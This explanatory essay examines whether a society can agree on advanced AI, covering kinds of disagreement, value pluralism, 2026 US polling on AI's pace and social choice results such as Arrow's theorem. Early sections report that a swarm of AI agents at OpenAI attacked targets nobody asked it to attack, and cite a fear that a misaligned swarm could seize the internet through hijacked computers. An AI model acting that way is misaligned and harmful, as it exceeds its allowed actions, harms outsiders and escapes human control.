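# Can a society agree on a shared future for advanced AI?

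## What would people have to agree on?

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work, as well as the frontier systems (the most capable of their day) now leading towards them. In late 2026 the frontier is moving fast. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement signed in July 2026 by 1,386 employees of such companies, says that the leading firms think they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems.

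Some choices about AI affect people who had no part in making them, even people who avoid chatbots. In 2026 a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) treats the episode as a warning for the whole industry. Employers who hand work to AI change the wages and bargaining power of people who had no say in the decision, and whoever controls the strongest systems may gain power over everyone else. Some steps are also hard to reverse. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies. So people who disagree about politics, religion and the good life will share the consequences, whether the society is one country or the whole world.

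### Four levels of agreement

Whether a society can agree about AI depends a good deal on what it is trying to agree about. There are at least four candidates:

- Ultimate ends, meaning what the future is for. Should people remain in charge of it? Should it hold as much happiness as possible, or keep faith with a religious tradition?
- Ground rules, meaning rights and limits that hold whatever ends people pursue, such as a rule that no AI system may control nuclear weapons.
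- Procedures, meaning who decides and how: a legislature, a treaty, a referendum, a company board.
- Particular measures, such as a pause on large training runs, a licence for them, or an audit by outsiders.

People can agree on a policy even if they want completely different futures. Suppose one voter, Ruth, hopes that AI will take over nearly all work and that minds quite unlike ours will one day spread across space. Another, Tomas, wants machines to stay tools, in a world his grandparents would recognise. Both vote for a law that makes companies submit their models to outside testing before release, Ruth because a catastrophe would wreck her project, and Tomas because a bad result would give the public grounds to stop. But the law only postpones their dispute, because when a model fails its test, Ruth will want it repaired and retested, and Tomas will want a ban.

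Two groups with different forecasts for AI have come close to this kind of agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo's group, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expected AI to transform the world radically within about a decade. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expected gradual change like that brought by electricity and the internet. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 joint essay in Asterisk, members of both camps backed mandatory transparency about safety measures, independent audits during and after training, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. They also agreed on a ground rule that current AI systems must not have autonomous control over critical systems. The two camps differed in their predictions but not obviously in their goals, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between a real Ruth and Tomas would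 be. The mechanism is still the same, since an audit makes sense under either forecast.

Agreement on one level doesn't bring agreement on the next, either. The political commentator Dave Karpf shares much of Amodei's diagnosis, including the point that a commercial race makes serious harm from AI more likely. But he disagrees about procedure, and in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he rejects the idea that the industry should police itself.

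### Agreement, compromise, consent and resignation

Suppose a country starts to require a licence for the largest training runs, and the heads of four AI companies all obey. The first agrees that licensing is the right policy. The second compromised by accepting a licence in return for quicker building permits, though she would still prefer none. The third consents, because she accepts that the legislature had the authority to decide, even though she thinks the policy is a mistake and got nothing in exchange. The problem of legitimacy is to explain what could give her good reason to consent. The fourth is resigned to the policy and obeys only because inspectors would otherwise shut her company down.

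These four look alike from outside, but their support for the law depends on different things. The first would stop supporting it if new evidence showed that licences do no good, and the second would stop if a promise about permits were broken. The third would reconsider if the government rigged the vote. A cut in the inspectors' budget would be enough to end the fourth's support.

In *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, the philosopher Robinson (2023) distinguishes agreement from compromise by the information each requires. People seeking agreement look for principles that everybody accepts, or would accept under idealised conditions, so they can mostly ignore the details of the dispute. Those details are necessary for a compromise, which has to work with the parties' actual positions. Robinson recommends looking for agreement first, to narrow the dispute, and then using another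 method for any remaining disagreement, which she expects to be common.

Resignation is easy to mistake for agreement. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They help set the current pace and asked for the tools to change it, so their continued work at the frontier is poor evidence that they think the pace is right.

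### Disagreements of fact, interest and value

Robinson also sorts disagreements by their source. Suppose Alice and Bob would both like to see a film, but they disagree about whether the cinema is open. This is a disagreement of fact, so they need evidence, and if they can't check, each can treat the other's opinion as evidence. Now suppose Carla and Dan want to go on holiday together, but she wants to ski and he wants to snorkel. They need to strike a fair deal, since there is no fact for them to discover. Robinson calls this a preference disagreement; in politics its most important form is a conflict of interest, where one option benefits one side more.

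Emma and Fred, by contrast, have a value disagreement, which is a disagreement about what matters or what is right. Both would enjoy a holiday, and both would give it up if morality required them to. Emma thinks they ought to donate the money to charity instead, while Fred thinks they have no such duty. They would still disagree about this if they agreed on all the other facts. Robinson thinks value disagreements are especially hard to resolve because the remedy isn't obvious. People could apply a moral theory, negotiate a compromise, or treat each person's opinion as evidence of the moral truth, but those who disagree about morality may also disagree about which of these to choose.

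Most live disputes mix all three, including the one over whether to slow frontier development. In September 2026 Amodei proposed a plan that would begin with outside evaluators who have employee-like access to every frontier company, followed by coordinated limits on the pace among companies in democracies, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported pacing and said it would be well worth the cost, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed an industry-wide slowdown, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (2026).

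Much of this quarrel is about facts. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, as badly misaligned as the one at OpenAI, could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He also thinks that an extra year or two of work on safety would greatly reduce the danger. Zuckerberg expects the market to do the job, because people won't want agents that don't do what they ask. These are predictions, and evidence bears on them. Zuckerberg's argument already has a visible gap, since a customer's displeasure mainly protects the customer, and the agents at OpenAI attacked outsiders. (The gap may not be fatal. A company whose agents attack strangers could lose customers too.)

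Some parties to the dispute also have a stake in its outcome. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and that it is preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. That is reassuring in Washington but presumably less so in Beijing. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026) reported that China called the idea a "Cold War tactic". Nvidia sells the chips that faster development requires. These interests don't show that anyone's forecast is wrong, but they help explain why outside verification appeals to people on several sides, who could then check claims without relying on an interested party's word.

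The disagreement over values is clearest when someone proposes stopping altogether. At a conference in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as those that predict protein structures. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). How much monitoring a ban would need is again a question of fact. But even if the two men agreed on that, and on how much the ban would reduce the risk, they could still disagree about whether the reduction justified the surveillance.

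Delay raises a similar problem. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause, partly because people would forgo the technology's benefits and partly because authoritarian states might build it first. A better forecast cannot determine how many deaths from delayed cures a society should accept to lower a risk to everyone.

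### Values without a common scale

People can agree on the facts and still choose differently. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin explained this with value pluralism, the view that there are many genuine values, that they conflict, and that some of them cannot be ranked on one scale. He rejected what he called monism, the view that every real question has one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, he describes liberty and equality as ancient human goals, yet writes that "total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs". Justice and mercy can conflict in the same way within a single person, without either being a mistake.

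According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Berlin held that values are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common scale for comparing them in the abstract and no value always takes priority over the rest. If a single function gave every possible future a number for how good it is, then one of any two futures would be better, or they would be equally good. Pluralists deny that any such function captures all that people value. Spizzirri (2026) concludes in *The Specification Trap* that designers of AI systems have no correct weighting of values to discover. They can list the options that no alternative beats on every value at once, but picking one still takes a weighting, an arbitrary choice or a human judgement.

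Incommensurable things may still be comparable, as Parfit (1991) argued in *Isaiah Berlin* against the philosopher John Gray's reading of Berlin. They can be roughly but not exactly equal, with neither better, a relation Parfit called imprecise equality. For example, a free society with a somewhat higher risk of disaster might seem neither better nor worse than a closely watched one with a lower risk. If the two were exactly equal, slightly reducing the free society's risk would make it better, but most people probably wouldn't think it did. Large differences still decide the matter, since hardly anyone would accept near-certain disaster for a little more privacy.

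If Berlin is right, nobody can calculate the correct future for everyone, and two well-informed people can want different futures without either being wrong. That makes it harder to agree on ultimate ends, but it is much less of a problem for agreeing on rules and measures. Berlin himself thought that people could soften such conflicts and reach compromises, and that the first public obligation was to avoid extreme suffering.

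### Are disputes about AI deep?

The philosopher Robert Fogelin raised a more pessimistic possibility in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (2005, first published in 1985). He argued that an ordinary argument rests on many shared beliefs and preferences that nobody mentions. Two people who argue over the order of their errands both assume that melted ice cream is bad. Two baseball fans who disagree about a player's statistics can check the record book. A deep disagreement, in Fogelin's account, arises when the underlying principles clash. The parties may then be unbiased, consistent and fully informed, and still have no shared standard for settling the matter.

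One of Fogelin's examples was the dispute over affirmative action quotas. Opponents assumed that only individuals can have moral claims, while supporters assumed that a social group can have a claim against another group. The two sides could agree on all the history and statistics and still be no closer to agreeing about quotas. Fogelin thought that argument in such cases is impossible, not just unsuccessful. He added that a dispute can be heated without being deep, and that deep disputes need not be common.

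*Deep Disagreements*, by Aikin and Talisse, sets out two premises for the conclusion that argument cannot resolve a deep disagreement: successful argument requires a shared background of beliefs, values and procedures, and the parties to a deep disagreement have no such background. The second premise looks weaker, since people who share nothing at all must be very rare. Feldman's *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking* (2005) rejects the conclusion and holds that reason can resolve even these disputes. Whether it can depends largely on what counts as a resolution. If both sides become less certain, each may have responded rationally, but a legislature still has to decide whether to license the next training run.

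Disputes about AI may be deep. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe their own outlook and that of the *AI 2027* group as rival worldviews, each with assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence that reinforce one another. Scott Alexander, one of the *AI 2027* group, treated self-improving AI as a central point of disagreement in his reply to them. Narayanan and Kapoor had barely discussed it, because they thought the real obstacles lay outside the technology.

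Yet the same people have worked together on indicators that could show which side is right. Before the joint essay, some of them spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and found none. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, traces the wider debate to whether AI is normal, which is largely a question about how the world works. So this looks more like an ordinary factual dispute in which the evidence is hard to interpret. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people may not be able to tell whether anyone has built human-level AI even after it happens, and a society may have to act before the evidence is clear.

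Deep disagreement seems more likely over whether an AI system can be wronged. That dispute would have the same form as Fogelin's two main examples, quotas and abortion, which both concern moral standing, that is, who or what can have a moral claim. Fogelin also noted that people can disagree deeply because they rank their preferences differently. The clash between Hendrycks and Hodak over safety and surveillance might be of this kind, though it is hard to know in advance. In *Knowing when Disagreements are Deep*, Adams (2005) considers how the parties could tell. For AI, the practical test is probably to settle as many of the facts as possible and see how much disagreement remains.

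## How far do people already agree about AI?

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from that year. Depending on the poll, between 55% and 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast, or that companies should slow down or stop.

| Pollster and dates (2026) | Sample | Choices offered | Too fast, slow down or stop | Democrats / Republicans |
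|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Companies should stop or slow down until safety can be evaluated, keep the current pace, or move faster | 77% | not published |
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly, or at about the right pace | 71% | 82% / 59% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | AI technology in the US is developing too fast, not fast enough, or about right | 64% | 76% / 54% |
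| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | The use of AI in the US is moving too quickly, too slowly, or at about the right pace | 59% | 64% / 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Companies should stop, slow down, keep the current pace, or speed up | 55% | 68% / 41% |

Quinnipiac and CBS polled about a week apart, and their margins of error were 3.5 and 2.5 points, so chance can't explain most of the 22-point gap between them. Wording probably explains a lot of it. Quinnipiac offered to stop or slow development "until their safety can be evaluated", which gives respondents a reason and an end date. CBS gave them neither. Only 12% of the CBS sample wanted to stop, against 30% of Quinnipiac's, and 37% were content with the current pace, against 14%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) carried the headline that Americans want to slow development but not stop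 it, and the second half of that looks sensitive to the question. (This isn't a clean experiment. For that, a pollster would have to put both wordings to random halves of one sample.)

Offering a "not sure" option seems to matter less. In February, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said about right, 2% said too slowly and 16% were unsure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three substantive answers, yet almost the same share said "too fast". The polls were seven months apart, but they suggest the majority doesn't depend on pushing undecided people into an answer.

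Questions about AI in general get more mixed answers. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them, though many people choose a middle answer when they can. In a recent Pew survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose the middle option. But Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reported an even split in early October, with 46% favourable and 45% unfavourable. This split is compatible with the polls on pace, since someone can like a chatbot and still want its makers to slow down.

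Republicans are less worried than Democrats in all four polls that report results by party. In three of them, a majority of Republicans still said that AI was moving too fast. The exception was the CBS poll, the only one with a question about what companies should do. So some Republicans may think AI is moving too fast without wanting companies to slow down.

### What agreement on pace leaves open

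A legislator could learn from these polls which direction voters favor, but not who should act, at what cost or for how long. In *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Balara (2025) reported little agreement among voters on who should regulate AI. In a February and March 2026 poll by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 52% said the federal government should lead, 15% said the states should, and a third were unsure. Yet 63% of voters in the January Fox News poll doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly.

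AI companies and the political parties do no better. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 23% in the AP-NORC poll trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) described a small Republican lead in a September poll by the New York Times and Siena, so neither party has a clear advantage. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked who should decide. International scientific organisations had the most support, followed by national regulators, independent scientific organisations and then technology companies.

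The strongest evidence that people would accept trade-offs for safer AI comes from Quinnipiac, where 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI down. But slower AI is an abstract drawback that seems to affect somebody else, and a specific price can change people's answers a great deal. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if the centre added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50. These questions were about building data centres, so they don't show that support for a slowdown would collapse too. But a slowdown also has drawbacks, such as delayed cures. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% expected AI to help medical research, but none of the five questions on pace mentioned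 that possible delay.

How long a slowdown should last is just as unclear. Quinnipiac asked about a slowdown until safety could be evaluated. The Future of Life Institute found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved their systems safe. An evaluation might take a few months, but developers might never produce a proof, so two people who support "a pause" could have very different delays in mind.

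In the December 2025 Fox poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. But in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% of adults called it extremely or very important that the United States be the world's leader in AI, and another 34% called it somewhat important. Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to choose one of the top two answers (54% against 34%), and people over 65 were more than twice as likely as those under 30. Respondents were also three times as likely to think China was ahead as to think the United States was. These polls don't settle whether Americans would slow down alone if China carried on. A person who favours "careful" development may assume that it would not set the United States back in the race, or may count losing the race among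 the risks.

Agreement can also be broad without being intense. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June 2026. In that poll, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. The title is a little unfair, because people may care about a danger but see no way to vote against it. Still, a politician who ignored the majority on AI in June would have had little to fear. That may have changed since, given the prominence of data centres in the midterm campaigns and the argument about pace in September.

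### Is opinion becoming more partisan?

YouGov's polls for The Economist suggest that Democrats and Republicans are moving further apart on AI. In the poll that ended on 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said that AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points (YouGov, 2026). By early October the gap had grown to 23 points, though the October figures cover only registered voters, which might explain part of the change.

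The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed mostly the same people twice and found no such widening (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The share of Democrats who said government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 77% in the spring to 80% in June and July, while the share of Republicans rose from 53% to 58%. Opposition to local data centres grew quickly in both parties, from 57% to 69% of Democrats and from 39% to 54% of Republicans.

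These results don't necessarily conflict. Annenberg's second wave ended on 19 July, before Amodei called for a slower pace and President Trump rejected the idea. Democrats then used that rejection against him in the midterm campaign. Voters often take cues from their party's leaders, who had given them fewer on this question before September. By late September, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. So the gap has probably widened since the summer, though a couple of polls taken during an election campaign are weak evidence of a lasting split.

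AI also started with unusually little polarisation by American standards. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports a spring survey that asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. But the question invites people to support their side, so the answers reflect party loyalty more than what people want done with AI.

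### More than two camps

Many people expect both good and harm from AI, though party figures can make the public seem divided into enthusiasts and opponents. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. These add up to 121%, so at least a fifth of the public expects both. By the same arithmetic, at least a quarter think both that AI will let humanity push beyond its current limits and that it will cross boundaries nobody should cross.

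Optimism doesn't reliably predict opposition to regulation either. In Annenberg's spring survey, 43% of people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country said government had done too little to regulate it. In the summer, 63% of heavy AI users said the same, not far below the 71% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month.

Differences between groups also change over time. In January, Fox found voters over 65 more likely than those under 30 to say that AI was moving too fast. By September, AP-NORC found more concern among the young, and Gallup (2026) reported that young adults' attitudes towards AI had cooled the most. The pollsters asked different questions, so the reversal may be smaller than it looks.

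The views of people who work on AI don't divide neatly into two camps either. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of frontier systems for at least six months, and researchers who studied existing harms from AI objected that it gave too much attention to speculative ones. Many observers came to see the debate as a contest between "AI ethics" and "AI safety". Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas argued in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (2024) that this was inaccurate, because the two communities share many concerns and the range of views is too diverse for any binary. They added that when opinions don't closely follow group membership, any majority is likely to include some members of each minority, which makes it less likely to oppress them. If opinion on AI does divide by party, Americans would lose some of that protection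 even if the share who want a slower pace stayed the same.

### Experts and other countries

In 2024, experts were much more optimistic about AI than the public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew, 2025) reports surveys of over 5,000 U.S. adults and about 1,000 people in the country who had written or spoken for AI conferences. It found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, against 17% of the public. But nearly the same share of each group, somewhat more than half, feared that government regulation would not go far enough.

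So expertise seems to change people's forecasts more than their attitudes to regulation. Those interviews took place before the events of 2026, and experts may have become more worried since. The company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were worried, but they chose to sign, so we can't tell from their number what share of their colleagues agree.

Gallup found that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern it called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Wealth can't be the whole explanation. In a 25-country Pew survey from spring 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with only 16% of people in South Korea, which is also rich. These surveys measured mood, which is a poor guide to support for any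 particular treaty, but they suggest that an American majority for slowing down is weak evidence about what the rest of the world would accept.

### Do people already share the values that matter?

Perhaps people agree more about values than about the particular policies pollsters ask about. In *What Do We Want From AI?* (Issues in Science and Technology, spring 2026), John P. Nelson argues that opinions about a new technology can change quickly as people learn about it, while the values behind those opinions stay fairly constant. Many of these are what the policy scholar Barry Bozeman calls public values, goals that almost everyone in a political community endorses even if they disagree about how to achieve them. In Bozeman's survey of more than 2,000 US citizens, over 90% supported values including freedom of speech, freedom of religion, gender equality and physical safety, and over 80%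 supported privacy, access to health care and economic opportunity.

Nelson wants governments and companies to start from these values and check how AI affects each one. He points out that Americans have built institutions this way before. Agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration grew out of widespread dismay at snake-oil medicines and adulterated food, which people could share without having a common philosophy.

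Some of the polling on AI supports him. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, with similar shares in both parties. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters of both parties would allow the most powerful systems only if people could shut them down and keep them under control. The institute is an advocacy group that chose its own questions, but its results on human control agree with AP-NORC's, so there seems to be real agreement on that ground rule.

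Agreement is weaker on other goals. The public values that Nelson and Bozeman use to assess new technologies include national security, widely shared prosperity and environmental health. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Republicans in the AP-NORC poll were more likely than Democrats to give high priority to economic growth and to competing with countries like China, while Democrats were more likely to give high priority to limiting environmental harm. Presumably few people in either party oppose prosperity or clean air. They disagree about how much each should count in government decisions about AI.

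Even people who share a priority may disagree about how to act on it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about the poll, fears a constant stream of self-driving trucks on his motorway. The government could protect him by banning those trucks, by paying for retraining, or by taxing the companies that replace him and giving him the money. The 8 in 10 who want to protect workers haven't said which of these they would support, and owners of haulage firms may oppose a ban.

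Nelson concedes much of this. He writes that everyone supports fairness in the abstract but that people disagree strongly about what is fair in practice, and he expects political argument and public deliberation to work through those disagreements. His argument is strongest when an option violates a value that almost everyone holds. It helps much less when two such values conflict, as they might if a slowdown made an accident less likely but a Chinese lead more likely. AP-NORC's respondents could rate human control and competition with China separately and call both very important, but a government deciding whether to slow down alone might have to put one of them first.

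## Can conflicting preferences be combined into one choice?

A government has to settle on one policy, even when a poll shows several majorities at once. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of rules that turn many people's preferences or judgments into one collective decision. Its results apply to any group that must choose together, whether a committee, a country's voters or a conference of governments.

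Conflicting preferences are fairly easy to combine when there are only two options, but problems arise with three or more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, only majority rule meets four conditions: it handles every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds to changes of mind, so that one switched vote breaks a tie.

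### Majorities that go round in a circle

Suppose a country must choose whether to race ahead with advanced AI (R), regulate it (G) or pause it (P), and its voters fall into three groups.

| Group | Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racers | 40% | R | G | P |
| Regulators | 35% | G | P | R |
| Pausers | 25% | P | R | G |

The pausers' ranking is coherent, though it looks odd. They want everyone to stop. If that won't happen, they would rather race than regulate, because they think regulation would only hand the lead to a worse country.

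R beats G by 65 to 35, because the pausers side with the racers. G beats P by 75 to 25, and P beats R by 60 to 40. This is a majority cycle, in which every option loses to another. Whichever option the government picks, a majority would prefer one particular alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described the problem in 1785.

The order of votes then decides the winner. If parliament starts with R against G, R wins and then loses to P. If it starts with G against P, G wins and then loses to R. If it starts with P against R, P wins and then loses to G. The option the chair holds back until last always wins, so a chair who knows the rankings can get any of the three results without changing anybody's mind.

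Other voting rules produce different winners. Under plurality rule, where each voter names one favourite (as Swedes did in their three-option referendum on nuclear power), R wins with 40%. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. For every 100 voters, G gets 110 points, R 105 and P 85, so G wins. The same opinions can therefore produce a race, regulation or a pause, depending on the method. The political scientist William Riker concluded from results like these that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea.

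That seems too strong if cycles hardly ever happen. If all rankings were equally likely, about 9% of large electorates choosing among three options would have a cycle, and the share rises with the number of options. Real preferences aren't random, though, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even small systematic departures from randomness can make cycles much rarer. The national polls on the pace of AI asked people for one answer each, not a ranking, so we can't tell from them whether the public's preferences form a cycle.

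### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps a cleverer rule would avoid the problem. Condorcet and his successors had examined voting rules one at a time. The economist Kenneth Arrow, while still a graduate student, instead listed some properties that a good rule should have and asked which rules have them. He assumed that each person ranks the options from best to worst, possibly with ties, and that the rule turns those rankings into a ranking for society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form:

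- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: society's ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
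- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always become society's, whatever others want.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five conditions when a finite group of at least two people chooses among at least three options. Pairwise majority voting violates only the social ordering condition.

The three groups of voters above show why. A group is decisive if society prefers one option to another whenever all the group's members do, whatever anyone else thinks. Suppose the racers and regulators together are decisive. Both prefer G to P, so society must too. Society must also rank R and P. If it ranks R above P, the racers have prevailed over everyone else, since only they prefer R to P. If it doesn't, P ranks at least as high as R. G ranks above P, so it must also rank above R, which only the regulators want. Either way, a smaller group has prevailed over everyone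 else on one pair of options.

Under independence, society must rank a pair of options the same way whenever people divide over it the same way, so the racers win this pair every time that division recurs. Their power also extends to other pairs. Suppose the racers can always get R above P, and they rank R above P above G, while everyone else puts P above both. Society prefers R to P because the racers do, and P to G because everyone does. So it must prefer R to G, however the other voters rank those two. Similar steps make the racers decisive over every pair.

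The same argument works for any decisive group split in two, so each split leaves a smaller decisive group. The Pareto condition makes the whole electorate decisive, so we can start there and keep splitting the decisive group until it has one member, who is a dictator.

A rule with no dictator that meets Arrow's other conditions must therefore produce a cycle for some combination of rankings. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, proved the theorem directly in this form. They also showed that some combination of rankings produces a cycle through every option. This is worse than a cycle among three of ten options, because the smaller cycle could still leave a fourth option that beats all the others.

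### Lies, agendas and private lives

Arrow took people's rankings as given, but voters may have reasons to misreport them. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that under almost any voting rule, a voter can sometimes get a better result by lying. Their proof covers every rule without a dictator that picks exactly one winner for every combination of rankings, doesn't use chance, and allows at least three options to win.

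In the Borda count above, honest votes gave G a narrow win over R. If a quarter of the racers falsely rank G last, G drops to 100 points and P rises to 95, so R wins with 105. But if all the racers do this, G falls to 70 and P climbs to 125, so they get the pause, which they like least. Borda reportedly responded to complaints about such tactics by insisting that his scheme was for honest people. A single voter will seldom change the result of a national election this way, but a party might, as might a delegation voting at treaty talks.

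Suppose policies differ in two or more ways, such as how fast AI develops and how much of it the state controls, and each voter prefers policies closer to their own ideal. Richard McKelvey proved in the 1970s that, unless the voters' ideals are arranged with unusual symmetry, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. Whoever controls the agenda could therefore steer the outcome by choosing which policies are voted on and in what order.

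The chain can even end at a policy that everyone likes less than the starting point. This can happen if the example includes a fourth policy, slow regulation, which is the same as G but with a permit office so slow that every voter ranks it just below G. Parliament starts with G. With everyone voting honestly, it replaces G with R by 65 to 35, R with P by 60 to 40, and P with slow regulation by 75 to 25. For this to work, the chair must know the voters' rankings and control the order of the votes, and the voters must not look ahead. Pausers who looked ahead would vote against replacing G with R, since slow regulation is their worst outcome.

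Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that respecting unanimous preferences can also conflict with personal freedom. He required only that at least two people each have a private sphere, meaning at least one pair of options between which that person's preference decides. No rule can guarantee this, respect unanimous preferences and avoid cycles for every combination of rankings.

Suppose Ruth looks forward to minds unlike ours, Tomas wants machines to stay tools, and someone offers them a single AI companion for use at home. Tomas would most like nobody to use it, but would rather use it himself than see Ruth become more attached to AI companions. Ruth would most like Tomas to use it, because it might change his mind, and would least like nobody to use it. If Tomas decides what happens in his home, nobody using it ranks above Tomas using it. If Ruth decides what happens in hers, Ruth using it ranks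 above nobody using it. But both prefer Tomas using it to Ruth using it, so the rankings form a cycle in which every option ranks below another.

The paradox arises because each person cares how the other lives. Many people probably have similar preferences about how others live with AI. A society that protects private choices must sometimes disregard these preferences, even when everyone affected shares them.

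### Majorities that contradict themselves

Groups run into similar trouble when they try to combine their members' reasons rather than their preferences. Suppose a three-member committee has to decide whether to slow AI development, and all three members agree that it should do so only if AI is dangerous and slowing it is feasible.

| Member | AI is dangerous | Slowing is feasible | Slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
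| Grace | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hugo | Yes | No | No |
| Ines | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the committee accepts each premise by two to one and rejects the conclusion by the same margin. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Modern work on it began with Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 discussion of courts. Polls can mislead for the same reason, since separate majorities for "AI is dangerous" and "we could slow it down" don't imply a majority for slowing down.

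In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved a general result about decisions of this kind, where the group must judge two claims and also whether both hold. They asked for a rule that

- accepts any combination of consistent individual judgments,
- always gives the group a complete and consistent set of judgments,
- counts all members equally, and
- settles each claim only by what members think of that claim, in the same way for every claim.

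No rule does all four. In a later review of the field, List drew the wider lesson that majority voting cannot guarantee consistent collective judgments on decisions above a certain level of complexity.

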